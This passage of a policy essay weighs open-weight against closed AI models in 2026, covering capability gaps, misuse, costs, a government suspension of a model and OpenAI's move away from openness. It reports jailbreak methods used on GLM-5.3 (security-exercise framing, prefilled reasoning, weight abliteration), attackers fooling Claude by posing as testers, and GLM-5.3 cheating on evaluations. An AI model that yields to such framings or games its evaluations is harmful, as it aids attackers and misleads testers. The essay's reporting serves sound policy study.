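A closed developer's nearest rivals are other closed developers, and Epoch's scores suggest that they are very close. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Two weeks later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. These differences are well within the margin of error. Bostrom imagined that a developer might need six months to make a finished AGI controllable. The lead of closed models over open-weight models, at four to seven months, is about as long as that, but it would have given none of these three developers much room to pause while the other two were so close.

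A lead over rival laboratories gives a developer time for control work before another organisation has the same ability and perhaps uses its computing power to build something stronger. The developer might be able to negotiate with that rival. A lead over open-weight models gives everybody else time to prepare for misuse, because once such a model catches up, criminals and hobbyists have the ability too. Nobody can negotiate with all of them, though few could afford to train a successor. Moonshot AI and Z.ai complicate this distinction because they publish their weights and also compete with the American laboratories to build the next model.

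It is also unclear how long the lead would last during a pause. Epoch's four-month figure measures how much earlier closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones, while both were still improving. If open-weight developers rely partly on distillation from closed models, a pause by the leaders might slow them down too, and the lead would last longer.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

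Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues argue that the safeguards Z.ai released were still very weak.

Researchers tested three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a plainly malicious request for help with hacking, but complied 64% of the time when they presented the request as an authorised security exercise. This rose to 92% when they wrote the opening of the model's private reasoning for it. They also altered the weights to suppress refusals, a method called abliteration, and the altered model complied every time. According to Kumari, it still did about as well as the original on general science, and other developers had posted their own modified copies within days of the launch.

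The report also suggests that a person might have to do little of the work. A researcher gave a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of the researcher's attention.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because customers who read that a free competitor is dangerous may pay for Claude instead. The comparison of safeguards also favours a closed product, since outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights. That difference is a fair point about open weights, but it does not show that Z.ai's engineers trained their model less carefully than Anthropic trained Claude. Only the 64% figure measures what a user can do with prompts alone, and Anthropic says the same approach failed against Claude.

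People with no stake in Claude's sales have confirmed much of the report. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Ament and colleagues, who also called their work a security exercise, met no refusals from the model and no intervention from any company that hosted it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, writes that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. Anthropic's wider conclusion, that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, is more a matter of judgement because it depends on what they could do before.

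The four-month lag may understate the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3. CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users, which criminals could not have used without stealing an account. Without GLM-5.3, they would have had to use a weaker open-weight model or get around the safeguards on a closed one.

### Misuse that nobody can count

Experiments show what attackers could do with these models, but there is much less evidence of what they have done, especially with open-weight models. In June 2026, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, and that some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its own limits. This shows interest, and probably attempts, but not a successful attack.

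Some cases of misuse involving closed models are better documented. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers had told the model they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed, closed the attackers' accounts and notified the victims.

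That campaign does not show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic could describe it because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no hosting company would have seen the requests. The victims might have found the intrusion, but malicious code is usually not enough to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

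Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 500 with downloaded ones. If hosts detect and report half of the attacks that use their services, and investigators trace 2% of the attacks with downloaded models to a particular model, the public record will contain 50 cases for hosted models and 10 for downloaded ones. Downloaded models would account for five times as many attacks but a fifth as many reports. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Popularity also distorts the record, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will probably see more misuse than a model that few people can run.

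Companies that host models can also miss misuse. The experiments on Firefox used GLM-5.3 through commercial services, and Ament and colleagues say they behaved just as a real attacker would, except that they called the work a security exercise. None of the companies stopped them. The advantage of hosting therefore depends a great deal on whether the host actually monitors its users.

### Defenders who use open weights

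Open-weight models have also helped at least one victim of a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

A company under attack has good reasons to want such a model. It must examine malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and a hosted model may refuse these tasks because its safeguards misclassify them as an attack. The company may also be unwilling to send records containing passwords to another company, particularly if that company's agents are the intruders. And it may need an answer within hours, while an application for vetted access could take days.

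Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes much further, arguing that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's claim fits large technology companies better than hospitals. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models openly, so he is no more neutral than Anthropic.

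Other security firms have found uses for open-weight models. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first one it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier performance in security work. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Releasing a specialised model like this may offer a better balance of benefit and risk than releasing a general one if it can find flaws but is bad at exploiting them, though attackers can also use a list of flaws.

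None of this required weights as capable as GLM-5.3's, since Hugging Face used the earlier model. A developer could also try to serve defenders by approving them for restricted hosted models before an emergency, so that the models do not refuse their requests during one. That would suit Mozilla, but it would not help a defender whom the host has never heard of, or one in a country that the host does not serve.

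### How far this applies to AGI

If open-weight models stayed as close behind closed models as they are now, people could download an AGI between a few months and a year after the first closed one. The gap might be wider if AI speeds up research most at the laboratories with the best internal models and the most computing power. Developers of open weights might also decide that AGI was too dangerous or too valuable to give away. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is short but shows that release is not automatic. But further advances may come quickly. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

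Open weights have caused no known catastrophe so far, but this is weak evidence about AGI. Most released models have not been capable enough to cause one, and attacks that used them would often leave no sign that a model was involved. The best observations also come from software, where four months of warning helps defenders far more than it would against an engineered virus.

The evidence from released models also includes very little about the control problem, and Irregular's tests are one of the few exceptions. In evaluations separate from the attacks, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to Pogorelec. This behaviour is mostly a nuisance to testers at today's level of ability, but it could be far more serious in an AGI, and the developer could not recall the released copies.

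## Who gains from open weights and from hosted access

Most people who use AI reach it through a hosted service. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. So people do not need open weights to use AI. Open weights might still make AI cheaper, or help people whom hosted services serve badly.

Hosted services have spread very unevenly. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, more than half of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A free website is of little use to people who lack a reliable internet connection or live in a country that the company does not serve.

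### Downloads, tokens and people

Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people use open-weight models. Websites that distribute models count downloads, but a health ministry might download a model once and use it to answer questions from a million patients. A programmer's automatic testing system might download the same model every night for a month without anybody using it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that downloads are good evidence of developers' interest, but that it is harder to tell whether that interest leads to real use.

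Tokens measure use more directly, because a host counts the text that a model reads and writes, but they don't show how many people use a model either. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that software agents overtook humans in February 2026 as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one account. One company's agents could easily use more tokens in a night than a school uses in a year. Marketplaces also can't count tokens processed on privately owned machines. Lambert (2026), who maintains a public collection of measurements of open-model adoption, calls all the available ones "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*.

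### How much cheaper open models are

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's data from May to September 2025. Open models, which here include any model with downloadable weights, cost on average 15.66% as much per token as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a test of advanced science questions. Yet they handled only 20.67% of tokens and earned 4.18% of revenue, which is roughly what a fifth of the tokens at about a sixth of the price should bring in.

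Competition between hosts helps explain the low prices. Sixteen companies on OpenRouter sold access to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. A host that charges too much for an open model loses customers to other hosts with the same weights.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which people had paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They estimated that switching would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. This is a large extrapolation from a marketplace with just under 1% of the market, and their other methods gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The estimate also considers only price and benchmark scores. A buyer may have built its software around one model, or may not trust a foreign one, and Nagle and Yue accept that such reasons could be rational.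 They estimated that open models were already saving their users much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. They also estimated, preliminarily, that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, so cheaper models do seem to spread use. But closed models have become cheaper too. In a 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues put the total fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold, so a tenfold difference between open and closed models seems less important for anyone who can wait for prices to fall.

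The finding that buyers neglect open models is out of date. Vercel, an American software company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Open-weight models handled 7% of its tokens at the end of 2025 and over 71% in September 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Figures for the months between are in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), its August report *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

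| Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price per token compared with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | One sixth |
| AI Gateway, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About one tenth |
| AI Gateway, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% | One sixth |
| AI Gateway, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | One eighth |
| AI Gateway, September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% | One eighth |
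| OpenRouter, late September 2026 | About 60% | 26% | About one quarter |

Part of the difference in price arises because buyers send simple jobs, such as sorting documents, to cheap open models and pay more for closed ones when a task is difficult. The two marketplaces also attract programmers who like to compare models. OpenRouter handles around 2% of the world's AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), and most of the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's services each week have probably never heard of it.

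A few heavy users may also account for much of the growth. In June, open models handled 29% of AI Gateway's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one in production, Constellation Research reports. The trend is too large to dismiss, but it is stronger evidence that programmers are saving money than that AI is reaching new people.

### What a small organisation would pay

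A legal advice charity might use an AI model to summarise letters and court documents, processing 100 million input tokens and generating 20 million output tokens each month.

In November 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Nagle and Yue. The charity would pay $125 for reading and $200 for writing, a total of $325 a month. If a hosted open model of similar ability is 90% cheaper, as Demirer and colleagues found, the charity would pay about $33 a month.

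Suppose the charity instead buys a $10,000 computer that can run a medium-sized open-weight model and lasts four years. The computer costs $208 a month. If it draws 500 watts day and night and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $54 a month.

| Route | Monthly cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | $325 | The provider can raise the price or withdraw the model |
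| Hosted open model | $33 | Client records still go to another company |
| Own computer | About $260 | Weaker model, and somebody has to maintain it |

The hardware figures are assumptions and current prices will differ, but the charity would need to do about eight times as much work before owning a computer became cheaper than renting the open model. The calculation also leaves out staff time, and a few hours of a technician's work each month could cost more than the hosted frontier model. A small organisation therefore saves money from open weights mostly because hosts compete, and it would buy its own computer for reasons other than cost.

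### What people can do with their own copy

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists keeping data on site and working offline among the benefits of open weights, along with adapting models to neglected languages and specialised professional work. A charity might have promised its clients that their records would never leave the building, and a rural clinic might need a model that works when the internet is down. A university could train a downloaded model on texts in a language with 50,000 speakers, even if no large company expected to profit from doing so. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, but the host decides which models it offers for this and for how long.

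Researchers also gain from open weights. Some work on how models reason internally requires direct access to the weights, and other scientists can repeat an experiment years later only if they can still get the same model. Even critics of open weights benefit. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic's staff could test how the model behaved with its refusals suppressed.

These benefits are plausible, and some are obvious, but there is little evidence of how many people enjoy them. The framework describes them in general terms, and Z.ai, which helped write it, has an interest in presenting open weights favourably. The marketplace data is little help, because Nagle and Yue exclude fine-tuned models and cannot see models that run on private machines. Their study therefore mainly covers people who use open models much as they would use closed ones. It could badly underestimate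 the total value of open weights, particularly to hospitals and governments with sensitive data.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A copy of the weights also protects its owner if a provider withdraws a model. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, three days after its release. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

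Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could do the same, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The interruption lasted nearly three weeks, slightly longer than the two weeks in Bove's headline.

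Someone in Kenya or Brazil who had built a product on Fable 5 had no say in this and no warning. With a downloaded model, they could have kept working. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also intervened with OpenAI around the same time, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The damage was probably modest in most cases, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A longer suspension of an established model would do much more damage. Open weights give users only partial independence, since a government can still forbid companies to host a model or stop them from buying the chips to run it.

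Being able to withdraw a model is valuable if the danger is real. In this case, Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had a reason to play down the problem. But if it was right, the order did little to stop attackers and interrupted everyone else's work. If Fable 5 had revealed something dangerous, nobody could have switched off a downloadable equivalent.

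### Hardware, and whether the releases will continue

The most capable open models are far too large for the charity's computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, compared with perhaps 16 in an ordinary laptop. If a suitable server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, that is over $8,000 a month before electricity. A university or a group of hospitals could share a server, but a village school could not afford one.

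Anyone without such a server can run a smaller model or choose among hosts, which can be in a different country from the developer. OnlyCFO reports that Chinese-built models account for about two thirds of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens, and that companies headquartered in the United States serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models. A customer can therefore often use a Chinese model without sending data to China.

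This dependence on Chinese laboratories is a weakness if they stop publishing weights. They might stop for safety reasons. The Wire China has argued that limits on open releases may now be necessary, although President Xi Jinping encouraged open source the day after Kimi K3 appeared. They might also stop for financial reasons, since competing hosts can sell a published model without having paid to train it. A developer that needs higher prices to pay for its next model therefore has a reason to withhold its weights. DeepSeek significantly raised the prices of its hosted flagship models in August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

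If new open-weight releases stopped, people could keep using the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind closed ones every month. Users would still have more time to find an alternative than if they relied on hosted access, which can end suddenly.

### Which benefits reach everyone

If benefiting all of humanity means letting everyone use AI, hosted services have done more so far. People need only a phone or computer and an internet connection to use them, and a company can offer them free. Open weights help by lowering prices and by serving people who need privacy, support for an uncommon language or independence from a foreign supplier. Some of the billion people who use hosted services may be paying less because their provider competes with open models, though we can't tell how many from the data from programmers' marketplaces.

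Hosted access has an advantage in protecting everyone from dangerous uses, as long as the host monitors its users. Open weights can help a user defend itself, as Hugging Face did, but they offer little protection to other people who are attacked with the same model.

Neither route guarantees everyone a share of the proceeds. Profits from hosted services go to the companies' owners. Open weights leave more money with buyers, but people who never use AI gain nothing directly from lower prices. The buyers in these studies are mostly businesses and programmers, who may or may not pass their savings on.

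Today's prices are also a poor guide to who would gain from AGI. A translator who pays $5 a month for a model can work faster and earn more, because her clients still need her. If an AGI could do the whole job, her clients could rent or download it as cheaply as she could. She would still have access, but it would no longer earn her a living. Much of the income might go to whoever owned the computers, and she would need another way to share in it, such as a public payment.

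## What OpenAI intended and what it did

If AGI made its owners rich and left other people without work, those people would depend on the owners' willingness to share. OpenAI has said from the start that it wants everyone to benefit from AGI, so its history is a useful test of how well a developer's intentions predict its conduct. That history is unusually well documented because Musk sued OpenAI, which responded by publishing some of its founders' private emails.

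### What the founders promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Altman told Levy that its work would be available to everyone. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, writes that OpenAI's original purpose was to publish its findings free of royalties. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, where it had to describe its mission and said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

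The founders were less committed to openness in private. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that he had understood that the mission did not require giving AGI away.

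The email is good evidence that OpenAI had its reasons for secrecy before it had anything to sell. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was a defendant, and its quotation from Sutskever ends in an ellipsis. We can also learn little from Musk's one-word reply about what he thought he was accepting. He could have agreed that a laboratory should withhold dangerous science without agreeing that it should become a business. People who joined or gave money to OpenAI in 2016 had only its public statements to rely on.

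In its early years, OpenAI also had a practical reason to publish. Bostrom observed in 2017 that talented young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about the public good. OpenAI's early papers are therefore weaker evidence that it intended to share AGI later.

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

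Some of Sutskever's view became public in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

The Charter also made the much more unusual promise that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

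A developer that kept this promise would give up the race, which the theory of races suggests is hard. But the promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to AGI. Two laboratories could make the same promise and still race to the end if each believed that it was ahead or that the other was careless.

The promise was still in the Charter in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions neither the promise nor the Charter. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. A company could do that while still competing. OpenAI said in its June 2026 policy agenda that Altman's five principles guide its work, so it is unclear how much the older promise still guides it. The Decoder reads the fifth principle, adaptability,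 as reserving the right to change course, though Altman promises under that principle to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI first visibly held back a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. Altman writes that the company was nervous about releasing the weights because it wasn't sure how they would affect society. OpenAI released the largest version nine months later, which suggests that the worry was sincere. If safety had been a pretext for keeping the model, the company would have had little reason to release it.

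Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but he says it led OpenAI to one of its most important ideas, iterative deployment, which means releasing each more capable system as it arrives so that society can adapt and OpenAI can learn from how people use it. A developer could in principle do this with downloadable weights, but OpenAI used hosted services, which let it monitor how people used a model and change the model afterwards. The public could therefore generally use these systems only through a product, whereas anyone could download GPT-2 by the end of its staged release.

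OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, almost six years later. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) describes the release as a way for OpenAI to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property private. OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it, and kept GPT-5, which it launched the same month, closed.

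### From charity to company

OpenAI says it changed its structure because building AGI turned out to cost far more than its founders had expected. Altman and Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders calculated that they would need billions of dollars a year; at even $1 billion a year, the roughly $135 million from donors would last about seven weeks.

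OpenAI says Musk and the other founders agreed in late 2017 to create a for-profit company, but disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left in February 2018. That December he emailed that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

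In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that limited what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and Mint reports that the company's share of the profits was capped at $100 billion, 100 times its investment. The cap was meant to matter only if AGI made far more money than an ordinary successful company would, and the nonprofit would receive any profits above it.

OpenAI later removed the cap on profits. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no limit on profits. OpenAI agreed on the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. The corporation's board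 decides how to weigh these interests. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

Others own 74% of the company's shares. Gioino describes this as the Foundation giving up 74% of its control, but control also depends on who appoints the board. Whether the change was bad for the public depends partly on how well OpenAI does. Suppose an early investor put in $1 billion and its stake eventually earned $500 billion. Under a hundredfold cap, $400 billion of this would have gone to the nonprofit, while with ordinary shares the investor keeps it all. But if profits never reached the cap, a quarter of the company would be worth much more to the nonprofit than a claim on profits above it. At the $852 billion valuation in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion on paper. So the restructuring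 probably gave the Foundation more money in the near future, but less of a claim on the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

### What the tax filings show

OpenAI also rewrote its mission over these years. The table uses the texts that Gioino collected from nine annual filings.

| Filing for | Sharing | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Helping the world build "safe AI technology" |
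| 2018–2020 | Removed | Same | Same |
| 2021 | No mention | Same | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | No mention | Same | Adds that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | No mention | Removed | Removed |

Ebrahim, who first noticed the last change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. He also worries that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. OpenAI replies that the words changed "to serve the same goal".

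The new mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", wording already in OpenAI's Charter. The Charter still has a section on long-term safety, so the filing is weak evidence that OpenAI suddenly stopped caring about it. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger, because regulators and courts can use a charity's stated purpose to judge what it does.

The filings were a poor guide to OpenAI's conduct. In its filing for 2019, the year it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI still described itself as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. It said the same for each of the next four years, while it was taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The Charter was a better guide, because OpenAI said there that it would need "substantial resources" and would publish less.

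### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of shifting to making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He mainly claimed that they had broken a charitable trust, the duty to use a charity's assets for its stated purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he also sought about $130 billion for the nonprofit, while The Free Press Journal puts the figure at $150 billion.

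On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

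Musk had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. He could not rely on harms from before a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI said that he should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed that he was too late. This fits the view that OpenAI's turn towards profit was visible years before the 2025 restructuring, but it doesn't show that the turn was justified.

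A ruling on the merits might not have addressed openness much either, because the claims concerned what OpenAI's leaders did with a charity's assets. A court could have found that they misused those assets without finding that OpenAI had to publish its research, or the reverse. The most direct evidence on openness from the dispute is still Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, which OpenAI published two years before the trial.

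Musk said he would appeal, calling the verdict a precedent for looting charities. An International Business Times article from later that summer mentions his vow to appeal but no further step. His company xAI announced an appeal in July 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

### Why OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's defenders usually explain its decisions by citing safety and the cost of compute, while its critics cite competition and private gain. Documents support all four explanations, but for different decisions.

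Concern for safety explains the early plans best. When Sutskever wrote his email, OpenAI had no product and had not yet worked out how much compute AGI would need. The Charter and the staged release of GPT-2 also fit this explanation. Safety explains much less well why OpenAI kept old models closed. By early 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek R1, which was far more capable than GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. OpenAI still had not released GPT-3's weights, though doing so would have added almost nothing to what criminals could do.

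The cost of compute is the best explanation for the for-profit company. Musk later had strong reason to dispute this, but his email of December 2018 matches OpenAI's account. A developer with large bills can still publish its weights. Meta, for example, could pay for its open-weight Llama models out of its advertising business. But OpenAI had no other business, and competing hosts could have undercut its price for any model it published.

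Competition mattered to the founders from the beginning. In February 2018 Musk forwarded an email about OpenAI's chances of counterbalancing Google, calling it "exactly right". OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough. A laboratory with this aim has an obvious reason not to share its methods with rivals, but OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less in the Charter.

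Competition can also make a company more open. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were already giving away models of similar ability, so OpenAI had less to lose by doing the same. It also signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, while keeping its best models closed. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that shares what its competitors have already made freely available.

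The evidence for private gain as a motive is mostly about who benefited, and people can benefit from a decision they made for other reasons. Investors and employees own nearly three quarters of the company, and nothing now limits their profits. Ebrahim and Musk both infer that money changed OpenAI's priorities, but Musk is a poor witness, since he had wanted a majority of the shares himself and now has a competing AI company.

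It is hard to separate private gain from the cost of compute, because investors who provide billions expect a return. The cap on profits is a partial test. Microsoft's investment passed $13 billion by 2024 while a cap was in place, so OpenAI could raise large sums without promising unlimited profits. But the investors of late 2024 insisted on removing the cap, and two months after the restructuring the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. OpenAI could argue that it had to lift the cap to keep up with its competitors. A critic could reply that it needed this much money only because it had decided to remain a leading AI developer.

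My best guess from these documents would put the causes in sequence. 

Worry about safety made the founders willing to make OpenAI less open, and the cost of compute gave them a reason to sell a product. Once they had a product and rivals, secrecy became normal. Private gain probably made these changes easier, but the documents do not show that OpenAI would have been more open without it.

The causes all pushed OpenAI toward closing at about the same time, so its history alone cannot show how much each one mattered. It does show that sincere founders and nonprofit status are not enough to keep a developer open. But one case does not establish that every developer will close, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai were still publishing the weights of very capable models in 2026.

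How well intent predicted the outcome also depends on which statement one takes as the intent. OpenAI did not do what Altman told Levy it would, but it did much of what Sutskever described in his email. It shared less science as its models improved, and it now offers its products to over a billion people. He also wrote that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AGI, but it is still unknown whether they will.

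### Whether anyone can believe a reversible promise

In 2017, Bostrom considered a path like OpenAI's, from open to closed. A laboratory that stops being open in time may preserve a lead when safety requires one. But if it can stop whenever it likes, Bostrom writes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows why this might matter for safety. In the model, the leader's level of safety is D/e, where D is its lead and e is enmity. Suppose e is 0.2 if the leader would share AGI's benefits and 0.8 if it would not. While the leader publishes everything, its rival thinks there is a 90% chance that it will share, so the expected value of e is 0.26. When the leader stops publishing, its lead doubles, but the rival now thinks there is only a 20% chance that it will share, so the expected value of e rises to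 0.68. Because enmity grows by more than the lead does, D/e falls.

| What the leader does | Lead, D | Enmity, e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps publishing | 0.1 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Stops publishing and loses trust | 0.2 | 0.68 | 71% |
| Stops publishing but cannot break its promise to share | 0.2 | 0.26 | 23% |

These numbers are invented, and the order of the first two rows could easily change. If trust fell only to 50%, closing would be slightly safer than staying open. But a promise the leader cannot break is safer than either, because it keeps both the lead and the trust.

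Bostrom suggests that openness might become hard to reverse if it became a cultural norm, or if developers made commitments they could not easily back out of. OpenAI made several commitments, and most proved reversible. It removed the cap on profits and could rewrite the Charter. Charity law was more of an obstacle, since OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general. But Musk's case shows how hard it can be for a donor to enforce a charity's mission, since even a donor with a good case can lose by waiting too long.

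### Whether a well-meaning developer could have succeeded

In late 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. He soon returned, and OpenAI got a new board. In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, the economist Joshua Gans concluded that the board's control could not have made AGI safer even if everything had gone to plan. He reached this conclusion even though he assumed that AGI can be made safe at little cost and that some funders will give up profits to get safe AGI.

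In Gans's model, a socially minded laboratory wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but has to cover its costs. It therefore sells only a safe version. A for-profit company can sell a safe version to most customers and an unrestricted version at a higher price to those who want it.

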